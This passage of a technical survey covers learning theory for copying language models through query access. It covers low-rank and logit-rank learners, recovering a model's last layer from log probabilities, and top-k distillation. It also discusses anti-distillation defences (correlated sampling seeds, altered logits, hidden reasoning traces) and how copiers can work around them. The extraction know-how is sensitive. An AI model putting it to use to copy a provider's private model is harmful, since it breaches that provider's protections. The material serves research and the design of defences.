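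Drawing the next symbol doesn't increase the expected divergence either. The divergence of the whole future is the divergence of the next symbol plus the expected divergence of what follows it, so the expected divergence after the draw can't exceed the total. Each step therefore adds only a small amount of divergence due to the finite samples, and over $T$ steps these amounts add up instead of multiplying. In the actual algorithm, weighted sums with negative weights can produce negative "probabilities", so Liu and Moitra use a version of KL divergence that replaces very small values with a floor.

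Because of this projection, the copy solves a convex optimisation problem for each symbol it generates, rather than using a fixed table of change-of-basis coefficients. Liu and Moitra present this as a theoretical example of a model that benefits greatly from extra computation during use.

### The guarantee

For any distribution of rank $S$ over strings of length $T$ from an alphabet of $O$ symbols, and any error $\eta'$ between 0 and 1, the algorithm's query count and running time are polynomial in $S$, $O$, $T$ and $1/\eta'$. With probability at least $1-\eta'$, it outputs a description of a distribution within total variation distance $\eta'$ of the original. Anyone with this description can draw strings from the copy in time polynomial in $S$, $O$, $T$ and $\log(1/\eta')$, without querying the original again. The copy is a next-token model, so it is both an evaluator and a generator.

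The polynomials are large. One lemma requires sampling about $(S/\varepsilon)^{10}$ prefixes, which is about $10^{13}$ for rank 2 and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The theorem shows that the difficulty doesn't grow exponentially, but the algorithm is impractical with the constants in the proof.

The learner sees only text, not the model's probabilities, and estimates every probability it uses by counting sampled symbols. Noisy parity distributions have rank 2, and if the Noisy Parity Assumption holds, no efficient learner can find an evaluator for them from plain samples. With chosen prefixes, an efficient learner exists for every low-rank distribution, including noisy parity, without any cryptographic assumption.

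### Do language models have low rank?

A model that can repeat what it reads has an enormous rank. Suppose a model repeats any string of 20 tokens with probability above ½ when a prompt asks it to. With an alphabet of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ such strings. After each of these prompts, the model puts more than half of its probability on a different string, so no row in the table of these probabilities is a weighted sum of the others. The rank is therefore at least the number of strings.

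Every prefix counts towards the rank in the theorem, however rarely the original produces it, so the guarantee is useless for such a model even if explicit requests to repeat something are rare. Ordinary text also refers back to names, figures and phrases from much earlier, and a small set of spanning prefixes cannot represent them all.

Golowich and colleagues consider hidden Markov models too simple to generate meaningful language, so they work with logit rank, a property of the table of log probabilities. Their learner reads the model's probabilities because sampled continuations provide too little information about unlikely tokens. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) showed that models of low logit rank can also express noisy parity, so plain samples aren't enough to learn these models either.

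### Choosing how the reply begins

Conditional sampling allows any prefix, but some chat models don't let the user begin the reply. This restriction doesn't matter for noisy parity if the 100-bit input is part of the prompt, because the copier can still choose it. If the model instead generates the input at the start of its reply, the copier gets random examples again and the problem is as hard as before. The copier could paste the beginning of a reply into the prompt and ask the model to continue it, but the model may assign different probabilities to the continuation than it would if the same text began its reply.

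Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, used an example to measure how large a disadvantage this restriction can be. Each model in the example has a secret sequence of $H$ tokens. As long as the reply has followed that sequence, the model gives the sequence's next token a slightly higher probability than the other tokens. After one deviation, every token is equally likely for the rest of the reply.

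Suppose the alphabet has two tokens, the favoured one has probability 0.75 and $H=100$. A learner that can return to prefixes it has already explored recovers the secret sequence by sampling the next token 74 times at each position and keeping the more frequent one. This takes 7,400 queries and succeeds with probability 99%. A learner that has to start each reply from scratch reaches the last position only if the model follows the first 99 tokens of the secret sequence, which has a probability of about $4\times10^{-13}$. It needs at least 780 billion queries to distinguish two models that differ only in the last token of their secret sequences and be right two-thirds of the time. The bound holds even if the interface shows the full next-token distribution at every position of every sampled reply, because a reply almost never follows the secret sequence far enough to reach the distribution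 that differs.

This lower bound matters less for a copier who wants a statistically close copy. The two models in the proof are within total variation distance $4\times10^{-13}$ of each other, so either is an excellent copy of the other. A copy that uses only the first 20 secret tokens and then flips fair coins is within about 0.003 of the original, and a copier can find those 20 tokens from some tens of thousands of ordinary replies. Control over the prefix is essential for a copier who cares about rare replies, such as a long chain of reasoning that succeeds only if every step is right. Rege's main concern is training of this kind, which rewards a model for a correct final outcome.

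Next-token models can continue any prefix as easily as they can write a text from scratch, but *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) points out that an efficient algorithm for producing whole strings need not provide an efficient way to continue from a prefix. For example, a program can pick two large primes, multiply them, and print the product followed by the primes. Continuing from a given product would require factoring it, so the program's owner couldn't offer efficient conditional sampling to customers.

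### When repeated draws are not independent

Majority votes and frequency counts work only if each query uses fresh randomness. An operator can remove that randomness by always returning the most likely token, or by storing the first answer to each prefix and returning it whenever the prefix is repeated.

A learner can recover a noisy parity even if the source stores its answers, as long as the source decides independently for each input whether to flip its label. The learner can submit a random input, then the same input with the seventh bit flipped, and compare the two labels. They agree with probability 0.82 if position 7 is outside $S$ and 0.18 if it is in $S$. By Hoeffding's inequality, 45 pairs per position are enough, or 9,000 queries for 100 bits. This works because many different inputs carry information about the same secret. A general sequence model may have no such redundancy,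 and one stored answer gives little information about the probabilities after that prefix.

Measuring how good a copy is also relies on averaging. In an experiment in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026), the estimated distance between a model and itself stayed above zero until repeated queries had averaged out the noise.

A provider can also correlate the answers that different accounts receive. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) designed such a defence against copiers who spread their queries over many accounts to avoid detection. The provider sorts queries into secret buckets by meaning and counts how many queries each account has sent to each bucket. It then derives each reply's random seed from the bucket and the count. No account gets the same seed twice, so the replies to any one account are independent and have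 exactly the usual distribution. But every account's third query to a given bucket, for example, gets the same seed, so if those queries are identical, the replies are too.

Suppose a copier tries to learn whether position 7 is in $S$ by sending the input whose only 1 is at position 7 once from each of 29 new accounts. All 29 labels are the same, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time instead of less than 0.01%. If one account sends all 29 queries, the error rate stays below 0.01%. The defence therefore can't stop an attack that one account can carry out with 2,900 queries. It is meant to stop copiers who need more data than one account can collect without attracting attention.

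For a simplified case without prompts, Diao and colleagues compare bounds on the gap between a student's average loss on the collected data and its true average loss. With $K$ accounts and $T$ queries each, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$ if all draws are independent, but only to $1/\sqrt{T}$ under the defence, because the extra accounts contribute only duplicates. With 50 accounts, the defence therefore makes the bound about seven times as large. When queries fall into $N$ buckets, the rate is $1/\sqrt{NT}$, plus errors that depend on how similar the queries in a bucket are. In theory, then, the defence has a substantial effect only when the copier has far more accounts than there are buckets in use.

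In the language experiments, a large Qwen3.5 model answered ten versions of each training question, and smaller models learned from the answers. Questions in the same bucket shared a seed 70% of the time, to allow for mistakes in sorting. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 44% before training, 73% after training on independent answers and 63% after training on correlated ones. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57% to 72% with independent answers and to 65% with correlated ones. Across the five combinations of student and benchmark, the students kept between 56% and 81% of the improvement they would have made without the defence.

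The defence made copying less productive, but copying was still quite useful. An image-generation experiment with 50 simulated accounts suggests that the defence also depends on strong correlation. Full coupling raised the student's Fréchet inception distance, an error score for which lower is better, from 8.5 to 29.8. When the shared part of the noise and the fraction of correctly sorted queries were both 0.7, the score rose only to 9.2.

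Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a copier who works out the buckets could send similar queries from the same account or reword them so they land in different buckets. They offer no formal guarantee against this. The defence also makes samples less varied for researchers who query a model from many accounts for legitimate reasons.

### Functions that stay hard with chosen inputs

Conditional sampling doesn't help a learner with pseudorandom functions, because their definition already lets the tester choose inputs. Suppose an efficient learner could submit prefixes and find a good generator for the distribution that outputs a random $x$ followed by $f_k(x)$. A tester with access to $f_k$ could answer all the learner's queries. If the prefix is part of an input, the tester completes the input at random and requests its value. If the prefix contains a whole input and the beginning of its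 value, the tester requests the value and returns the rest. A prefix with a wrong value has probability zero, so the tester can continue it by any fixed rule. The generator would then produce correct pairs for inputs the tester never requested, and the tester could use them to distinguish $f_k$ from a random function, which contradicts pseudorandomness.

This is compatible with Liu and Moitra's theorem because these distributions have very high rank. In the table with a row for each $x$ and a column for each possible value, each row has one nonzero entry, so the rank is the number of different values the function takes. For a truly random function from $n$ bits to $n$ bits, that is about 63% of $2^n$.

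Digital signatures also remain secure when the copier chooses the prefixes, because their definition of security already covers a forger who chooses which messages get signed. A copier who can make a model sign chosen messages still can't efficiently learn to sign others, even though each signature is easy to check.

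## Reading the model's probabilities

Suppose a model gives a token a probability of one in a million, and a copier wants to estimate that probability to within 10%. The copier has to see the token about 100 times, because a count of 100 typically has an error of about 10. That takes about 100 million sampled replies. If the copier can read the model's probabilities directly, one query gives the exact value.

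Reading probabilities reduces the number of queries less for noisy parity. When an input has a single 1, the label's probability shows whether that position is in the secret subset $S$, so a 100-bit secret takes 100 queries instead of the 2,900 that guaranteed success with majority votes. Reading probabilities doesn't reduce the number of queries for pseudorandom functions, because the value for a given input is certain and one sample already shows it.

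Such a rare token has almost no effect on total variation distance, but it can make a large difference when the learning algorithm in this section adds and subtracts logits. Golowich and colleagues illustrate this with two tokens that have logits of 60 and 0 in one source and 60 and 30 in another. The second token has a probability of about $10^{-26}$ in one source and $10^{-13}$ in the other, so in practice nobody could tell the sources apart from samples. If a calculation divides all the logits by 60, however, the first token has a probability of 0.73 in one case and 0.62 in the other.

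### The extended logit matrix

In October 2025 Golowich, Liu and Shetty introduced logit rank in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They use mean-centred logits, which are log probabilities shifted so that they average zero over the alphabet:

$$L(z\mid h)=\ln P(z\mid h)-\frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z'\in\Sigma}\ln P(z'\mid h).$$

The extended logit matrix has a row for each history $h$ and a column for each pair of a future $f$ and a token $z$. Each entry $L(z\mid hf)$ is the logit of $z$ after the model has read $h$ and then $f$. The row for $h$ contains everything needed to continue $h$. The model has logit rank $d$ if this matrix has rank at most $d$ for every choice of histories and futures.

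Take noisy parity with two input bits, both of them secret, and 10% noise. If the history is the first bit, the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1.10&-1.10&-1.10&1.10\\0&0&-1.10&1.10&1.10&-1.10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row is for a first bit of 0 and the bottom row for a first bit of 1. The first two columns are the logits of the second bit, which is a fair coin flip. The next two are the logits of the labels 0 and 1 when the second bit is 0, and the last two are the logits of those labels when the second bit is 1.

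*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* shows that every noisy parity has logit rank at most 2, because the table never has more than two distinct rows. Mean-centring makes one row the negative of the other, so the rank is 1. Even at rank 1, plain samples aren't enough to learn every model.

Low logit rank still allows a model to copy earlier text, which low ordinary rank rules out. A source that writes $n$ random bits and then repeats them has ordinary rank $2^n$, but a model of logit rank at most $n+1$ can approximate it arbitrarily closely. The model stores the $n$ bits and a constant. When it repeats a bit, the logit for 1 is a large number $C$ times the stored bit, and the logit for 0 is $C/2$. For 20 bits, the source's ordinary rank is about a million, while the model's logit rank is at most 21.

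The remembered numbers form the hidden state of an input-switched affine network, a simple recurrent network that Foerster and others proposed in 2017. The state $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. At each step the network computes the logits $Bx$ for a fixed matrix $B$, draws a token $z$, and replaces $x$ with $A_zx$, where $A_z$ is that token's own matrix. Golowich, Liu and Shetty proved that if the matrices may change from one position to the next, a model has logit rank at most $d$ exactly when such a network generates it. For noisy parity, the state is a single number that starts at 1 and changes sign whenever a 1 appears in a secret position. The label's two logits are 1.10 and −1.10 times the state.

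Modern networks also compute their logits by multiplying a hidden state by a fixed matrix, but this doesn't guarantee a low logit rank, because it limits the rank of only the columns with an empty future. The hidden state after $hf$ can depend on $h$ and $f$ in an arbitrarily complicated way, so the rank of the whole table can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Researchers therefore have to measure whether trained models have low logit rank.

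### What trained models look like

The October paper built tables from up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, taken from Wikipedia articles and other text. To keep the tables manageable, it included only the 50 most likely tokens for each future. It used small open models from the OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba families.

The singular values of a table are the sizes of its independent components, and the best approximation of rank $r$ keeps the $r$ largest. In OLMo-7b, the $i$-th singular value shrinks roughly as $i^{-0.536}$. When the exponent is above ½, some fixed rank achieves any given relative error however large the table is, but when it is below ½, the required rank grows in proportion to the table. Most of the models had exponents slightly above ½, while OLMo-1b had an exponent of about 0.374 before any training. Training therefore creates the structure, and does so early on. Tables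 with up to 16 times fewer entries showed nearly the same decay, which is the main reason to expect it in tables too large to build.

A second experiment tested whether the relations between rows carry over to new text. The researchers wrote the row of a target passage as a weighted sum of the rows of 40,000 other passages. They generated 15 more tokens by applying the same weights to OLMo-1b's logits after those other passages. The result was closer to OLMo-1b's own distribution than the model's output was with only the last five tokens as context. Weights fitted only to the next token were accurate for that token but soon became inaccurate for later ones.

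In December, Golowich and colleagues measured the error in a form that a learning theorem could use. They sampled 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens from OLMo2-1b and computed the average absolute error of the best approximations they could find at ranks $d$ from 5 to 500. The error fell roughly as $d^{-0.1}$, so a hundredfold increase in rank removes only 37% of it. Halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank, so these models have low logit rank only in a loose sense.

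### Learning a model from its logits

If the logit rank is exactly $d$, a fairly simple algorithm can copy the model. For each position in the text, the learner keeps a list of histories and a list of futures, which index a table of logits. It repeatedly looks for another history and future that would raise the table's rank and adds them to the lists, which can happen at most $d$ times per position. When it finds no more, it solves linear equations for the matrices of an input-switched affine network. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* proves that this takes polynomial time and gives a copy within any chosen total variation distance of the original.

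A real model's table has only approximately low rank. Almost every new history therefore raises the exact rank, and the search doesn't stop. The December algorithm is designed for this case. Its basic idea resembles Liu and Moitra's method for low-rank models, which continues a new history by combining the futures of a few stored ones. Each row of logits is exponentially long, but Liu and Moitra's remedy of sampling some futures fails here for the reason given in the two-token example. The learner doesn't know in advance which weighted sums it will need, and futures that are very unlikely after the stored histories may matter in those sums.

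The learner instead finds the important futures by making mistakes:

1. For each position, it samples many histories from the original. It chooses a small basis whose logits on the current list of futures can reproduce those of nearly all the others, with weights between −2 and 2.
2. It draws fresh texts from the original and finds weights on the basis histories that represent each text at every position.
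3. It uses these weights to predict logits further along in the texts, and queries the original to check them. If a prediction is too far off, it adds the future that exposed the error to the list and returns to step 1.
4. If all the predictions pass, it stops and stores the basis and its logits.

Each future added to the list reveals a direction in $d$-dimensional space that the earlier ones had barely measured. This can happen only about $d$ times per position, up to logarithmic factors, so the learner soon stops.

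Step 2 has to keep the weights small. The logits after $hy$ are already part of the row for $h$, so moving from one token to the next is simpler than in Liu and Moitra's method, where Bayes' rule rescales the weights. But the learner still has to rewrite the row for each $hy$ in terms of the next basis, and repeated rewriting can make the weights grow exponentially, as in the low-rank case. Liu and Moitra prevent this with a projection that minimises KL divergence. That doesn't work here because the learner would have to exponentiate and normalise the weighted sums of logits to get probabilities, and the minimisation would no longer be convex.

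Golowich and colleagues avoid the projection by choosing the weights for all positions at once. Let $h_{s,i}$ be the basis histories that precede the $s$-th token $y_s$, let $c_{s,i}$ be their weights, and write $L(f\mid h)$ for the logit of the last token of $f$ after $h$ and the rest of $f$. The weights must satisfy

$$\sum_i c_{s+1,i}\,L(f\mid h_{s+1,i})=\sum_i c_{s,i}\,L(f\mid h_{s,i}\,y_s),\qquad |c_{s,i}|\le 2,$$

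for every position $s$ so far and every future $f$ on the list for the next position. These are linear equations and inequalities, so the learner can solve them with linear programming, a standard and efficient method. A solution exists for nearly all texts because of how the learner chose the basis. Since the weights stay bounded at every position, the errors add up along the text instead of multiplying.

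To generate each token, the copy solves a linear program of this kind for the tokens it has written so far. It then computes the next token's logits from the weights, converts them to probabilities and samples a token. Like Liu and Moitra's copy, it makes no further queries to the original and is both a generator and an evaluator.

Another advantage of the algorithm for real models is that it builds its queries from sampled text. Each query joins the beginning of one sample to the middle of another, with an arbitrary token between them. The low-rank approximation therefore has to be accurate only on average over such combinations, which is close to what the OLMo2-1b experiment measured. A learner that chooses its own prefixes may query strings that the original model would almost never produce, where the approximation isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

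Golowich and colleagues demonstrated a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The copy had rank 4,000. Given the prompt "Once upon a time", it produced a story about a baby bear who was upset but "still soundly looked down the newspaper". The samples are readable and mostly grammatical, but they don't always make sense. Readable samples don't show that the total variation distance is small, and stories for small children are an easy case.

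### How far the theorem is from practice

For texts of $T$ tokens, the theorem guarantees a copy within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ after about $T^{13}d^4|\Sigma|^4/\varepsilon^4$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 tokens and an alphabet of 50,000, that is more than $10^{44}$ queries before including the factors for the rank $d$ and the error $\varepsilon$. Like Liu and Moitra's theorem, the result describes how the difficulty grows.

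The condition on the model is a more serious problem. The model's average approximation error at rank $d$ must be below about $d^{-9.5}$, and lower still for long texts and large alphabets. At rank 100, the limit is about $10^{-19}$. Raising the rank doesn't help, because the limit falls far faster than the measured error, which shrinks only as $d^{-0.1}$. So the theorem doesn't apply to OLMo2-1b, let alone to a frontier model.

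Golowich and colleagues ask whether the condition could be independent of the rank. It would then be possible to satisfy in principle, but at the measured rate, reducing the error by a factor of 100 would require increasing the rank by a factor of $10^{20}$. For a useful guarantee, someone would have to prove that the algorithm tolerates errors as large as those in real models, or find a better description of those models than low logit rank. The TinyStories copy is some evidence that the algorithm works better than has been proved.

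### Could samples replace the logits?

A copier that can't read the model's probabilities could try to estimate the logits by sampling many continuations of the same prefix. If every mean-centred logit lies between −10 and 10, a token in an alphabet of 50,000 may have a probability as low as $4\times10^{-14}$. Estimating its logit to within 0.1 would take about $2\times10^{15}$ samples for a single prefix. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the size of the logits.

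Some interfaces let the user set the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the model draws a token. A high temperature makes rare tokens more common. At a temperature of 10, the logits in this example lie between −1 and 1, and no token has a probability below about 3 in a million. The copier has to multiply its estimates by 10 to recover the original logits, which also multiplies the errors, so it needs about 4 billion samples per prefix. This is hardly practical, but the number of samples is polynomial, and Golowich and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore still holds with this kind of access.

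It is an open problem whether a learner can avoid exponential time using only ordinary samples from chosen prefixes. For example, suppose a source writes random bits and then a last bit whose logits are a huge multiple of the sum of three parities, each counted as 1 or −1. This source has logit rank at most 3. A logit query reveals the sum, but a sampled last bit reveals only its sign, which is the majority vote of the parities. An efficient and sufficiently accurate learner that used only samples could efficiently learn every function of this type, including weighted votes among many parities, from its values at chosen inputs. Golowich and colleagues believe that nobody knows how to do that.

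The question has become more important since it was posed, because the leading interfaces now return only a short list of log probabilities or none. Even a list of the 20 most likely tokens changes from one prefix to the next, so a logit table built from such lists would be mostly empty. The algorithm's spliced queries also need an interface that continues any text it is given, which some chat models don't allow.

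### Recovering the last layer

Log probabilities can also reveal part of the network itself. If the final hidden state is a list of $d$ numbers $g$, the logits are $Ug$, where the matrix $U$ has one row per token. For a model with an alphabet of 128,000 tokens and $d=4{,}096$, every list of 128,000 logits lies in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions. A copier who collects more than 4,096 full lists can find $d$ by computing the rank of the table they form. The lists also determine $U$, up to an unknown change of coordinates in the hidden state.

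In 2024 Carlini and others, and separately Finlayson and others, showed that this works through a commercial interface. Carlini's group recovered the last layer of a production model whose weights were private. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) also recovers the parameters of an earlier step, in which many networks normalise the hidden state just before the last layer. This step puts all the outputs on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipsoid, and the paper's algorithm finds the parameters by fitting that ellipsoid. An ellipsoid in about 4,096 dimensions has more than 8 million coefficients, and each output supplies only one equation, so the fit takes millions of queries.

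The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B has only about half a billion of the model's 8 billion weights, and it doesn't show how the other layers compute the hidden state. But a copier can use it to determine how much a partial list of probabilities reveals. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that the logarithms of probability ratios are linear functions of the hidden state. The probabilities of $k$ tokens give $k-1$ independent ratios, and the hidden state has $d$ unknowns. Anyone who knows $U$ can therefore work out the whole distribution from $d+1$ log probabilities, but in general not from fewer.

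*The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested this threshold on seven open-weight models with hidden states of 2,048 to 8,192 numbers. In all seven, $d+1$ log probabilities were enough to reconstruct the full distribution almost perfectly. In the three Qwen3 models, the error first dropped to nearly zero at exactly $d+1$. An interface that returns 20 log probabilities gives 19 equations for thousands of unknowns.

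### Training on text and training on probabilities

In practice, copiers use gradient descent rather than linear programs. They can train a student on text that the teacher wrote, or train it to match the teacher's probabilities at every position. If the text comes from the teacher's unaltered distribution, both methods minimize the same objective, because the average gradient of the log loss on a token drawn from the teacher equals the gradient of the KL divergence from the teacher's full next-token distribution. Using the probabilities removes the randomness of drawing a single token, so the student learns more from each text, but a copier who has only text can make up for this by using more of it.

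A truncated list of probabilities, by contrast, changes the goal. The usual method takes the teacher's $k$ most likely tokens, rescales the teacher's and the student's probabilities for those tokens so that each set adds up to 1, and compares the two sets. This comparison ignores how much probability the student gives to all the other tokens combined. In an example by Khanbayov and Kurban, the teacher gives the four tokens on the list a total probability of 0.8. A student that gives them a total of 0.4, in the same proportions, has a loss of zero, although its true KL divergence from the teacher is 0.335 nats.

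The same effect appeared when Llama-3.2-1B was trained on the 256 most likely tokens of Llama-3.1-8B. The teacher assigned 2.2% of its probability to tokens outside the list. The student assigned them 7.8%, compared with 4.7% for a student trained on full distributions. Adding the ordinary log loss on the training text reduced the difference between the students to about a quarter of its original size.

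The effect of a shorter list on the copy's quality depends on how the student trains. When training used existing text and included the log loss, the student trained on full probabilities reached a perplexity of 11.66 and the one trained on lists of 256 tokens reached 12.15, a difference of 0.06 bits per token. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the log loss per token in nats.) The choice of teacher and student mattered more than the length of the list, and for two Qwen3 pairs a list of 1,024 tokens gave slightly better results than full distributions.

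Truncation did far more damage when the student wrote the text and the teacher's probabilities served as corrections. Where the teacher was fairly sure of the next token, a list of 100 tokens gave a KL divergence of 0.45 nats, compared with 0.42 for full distributions. Where the teacher was unsure, the list gave 4.03 nats and full distributions gave 0.59. This training included no log loss on text, so nothing constrained the probability the student gave to tokens outside the list.

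Comparisons between probabilities and plain text are less clear. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, trained students on reference answers, with or without the teacher's probabilities for those answers. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher, adding probabilities in the standard way raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter student on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 68.4% to 73.1%, and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter student from 58.8% to 62.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher, both students did slightly worse. These results show what the probabilities added to correct answers written by someone other than the teacher, but not how a student trained on the teacher's own text would have done.

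Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, did use the teacher's own output. Their students were pruned versions of Qwen3-32B that learned to sort financial headlines into 35 classes. One group matched the teacher's probabilities, and the other trained on its labels or full written responses. The content of the teacher's output had a large effect. Students that matched probabilities on the label alone lost more of their general knowledge, while training that included the teacher's reasoning restored some of what the pruning had removed. But the first group's training adjusted the student's weights directly, while the second group's trained only small add-on matrices, so a difference between the groups can't be attributed to the probabilities alone.

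### Altering the logits

A provider that wants to offer probabilities can alter them to make them less useful to someone copying the model. Fang and colleagues multiply each list of logits by a fixed matrix close to the identity. They train the matrix to keep the correct next token likely and to give a stand-in student gradients that point away from those the original logits would produce. In one run, the angle between the two gradients settled at about 102 degrees, so a training step on the altered logits slightly undid what the student would have learned from the original ones.

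On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student fell from 62.9% to 51.0% with one distillation method, below the 58.8% it reached without any probabilities. The larger student lost less, falling from 73.1% to 71.7% with standard distillation, so the altered probabilities still helped it. On the harder MATH-500 problems, its score fell from 50.8% to 44.0%, but the teacher's score also fell, from 53.8% to 50.4%.

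Fang and colleagues justify the method by proving that multiplying the logits by a matrix can't increase the information they carry about the prompt, but the proof doesn't show that the information decreases. An identity matrix plus a small correction almost always has an inverse, and when it does, the altered logits carry exactly the same information as the originals. The defence instead works by misleading a particular kind of training.

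Altering the logits also can't stop a sufficiently good copy. The answers customers receive from the altered logits must be nearly as accurate as before, so a student that closely reproduced the altered distribution would be nearly as accurate too. The students in the experiments were too small or had too little training to do that. A copier who notices that the probabilities are harming the student can also ignore them and train on the text. Fang and colleagues describe two defences from 2025 against training on the text. One shifts the probabilities from which the teacher samples its reasoning, to raise the loss of students trained on the result. The other retrains the teacher's last layer so that its output is harder for a stand-in student to imitate.

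## Hidden and visible reasoning traces

The strongest language models write a reasoning trace before they answer. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* that the providers of GPT, Claude and Gemini typically show only the final response or a brief summary of the reasoning, to make distillation harder. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) found in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* that the summaries for GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, had a median length of about 592 tokens, and that the full trace was typically about four times as long. DeepSeek's open-weight model R1, by contrast, shows its whole trace.

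Hiding the reasoning trace can turn an easy learning problem into an infeasible one, according to theorems from 2025 and 2026. Yet in experiments, student models have improved when trained on other models' answers without the traces.

### One rule applied many times

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a deterministic rule $f$ that maps any string of tokens to one next token, like a model that always returns its most likely token. Starting from a prompt, the model generates $T$ tokens by repeatedly applying $f$ and appending the result. The last token is the answer, and the $T-1$ tokens before it are the reasoning.

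The learner knows a class of rules that contains $f$. It sees random prompts, either with the answers alone or with the full traces. In both cases only its answers to new prompts count, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ it must get at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them wrong.

If the class contains $N$ rules, $\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$ examples are enough, even without traces and however long the model reasons.

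For infinite classes, the usual measure of size is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Suppose the tokens are bits and the class has VC dimension $D$. Joshi and colleagues proved that these numbers of examples are enough:

$$m_{\text{answers}}=O\Big(\frac{TD\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\Big),\qquad m_{\text{traces}}=O\Big(\frac{D\ln T\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

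With $D=100$ and $T=1{,}000$, the product $TD$ is 100,000, while $D\ln T$ is about 690.

The bounds differ because the rule could have acted on many more inputs when the trace is hidden. By a standard lemma, a class of VC dimension $D$ produces at most $(eM/D)^D$ patterns on $M$ inputs. With $m$ visible traces, the learner sees all $mT$ prefixes on which the rule acted, so the logarithm of the number of patterns is at most about $D\ln(mT)$. With hidden traces, the rule could have acted on any of up to $2^T$ continuations of each prompt, so the logarithm can grow in proportion to $TD$.

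In general, a learner that sees only answers can't avoid this growth. For any $D$ and $T$, Joshi and colleagues constructed a class of rules that no learner can reliably learn from fewer than $DT/2$ answers. Every such learner has at least a 0.8 probability of getting at least a quarter of new prompts wrong on some rule in the class.

### Linear thresholds

Hiding the trace can also make learning take far more computing time, even for a simple rule such as a linear threshold. This rule multiplies each of the last $d$ bits by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. For example, with $d=2$, a weight of −1 on both bits and a constant of 0.5, the rule outputs 1 only after two 0s. Given the prompt 00, it outputs 1, then 0, then 0.

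Let $u$ be the unknown weight on the second-to-last bit, $v$ the weight on the last bit and $c$ the constant. A learner that sees the trace gets one inequality from each token: $c\ge0$ because 1 followed 00, $v+c<0$ because 0 followed 01, and $u+c<0$ because 0 followed 10. Linear programming solves such inequalities efficiently, even with thousands of weights. A learner that sees only the prompt and the answer 0 can't write down these inequalities, because it doesn't know the rule's inputs at the second and third steps. It would have to consider four possible pairs of hidden tokens, and $2^{T-1}$ possibilities for longer traces.

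Joshi and colleagues proved that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient method avoids this difficulty. With suitable weights and a suitable prompt, an iterated linear threshold can simulate any constant-depth threshold circuit, a network with a fixed number of layers in which every gate is a linear threshold. Learning such circuits is infeasible if, for example, RSA encryption is secure or certain lattice problems are hard, so under either assumption no efficient learner that sees only answers can guarantee any fixed error rate below 50%.

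There are only $2^{O(d^2)}$ different linear thresholds on $d$ bits, so on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon$ answers are enough to identify a good rule, whatever the length of the trace. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from a shortage of data. Joshi and colleagues don't know whether traces reduce the number of examples needed for this class, so the proved advantage of traces is in computing time.

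*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) gave an earlier theory in which each step has its own rule. It proved that if a learner needs $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ examples for any one rule, then $m(\varepsilon/T,\delta/T)$ traces are enough to learn all $T$ rules, because the learner can allow each step an equal share of the total error. Since $m$ usually grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, the number of traces grows in proportion to $T$, which is unavoidable when the rules are unrelated. A language model uses the same weights at every step, so the smaller bound of Joshi and colleagues fits it better.

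In Malach's version, each step can compute one gate of a circuit, so a chain of linear predictors can carry out any efficient computation, and a learner can acquire it efficiently from traces. Joshi and colleagues obtained a similar result using the same rule at every step. They constructed a class that can run any program and that a learner can acquire from traces in polynomial time. The number of traces needed depends on the program's length and at most weakly on how long it runs.

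### Parity in two-bit steps

Parity without noise shows how a trace divides a hard problem into easy ones. Suppose a source computes the parity of a secret subset by keeping a running sum modulo 2. If the subset is $\{1,3,4\}$ and the input is 10110, it adds the first and third bits to get 0, writes that down, then adds the fourth bit to get the answer, 1. Each token it writes is the sum of two earlier tokens.

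A learner that sees the trace only has to find which two earlier values each step combines. With 100 input bits and a secret subset of 50, the trace has 49 steps, and each step has fewer than 11,000 possible pairs. A wrong pair matches the written token in half of all random examples, so the chance that it matches in all 30 examples is about one in a billion. Thirty traces are therefore enough to identify the whole subset with more than 99.9% probability.

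A visible trace helps learners that use only averages, which can't efficiently learn parity from answers alone. Such a learner can use the trace to estimate how often a token equals the sum of a given pair. This average is 1 for the right pair and ½ for a wrong one, so about half a million approximate averages are enough.

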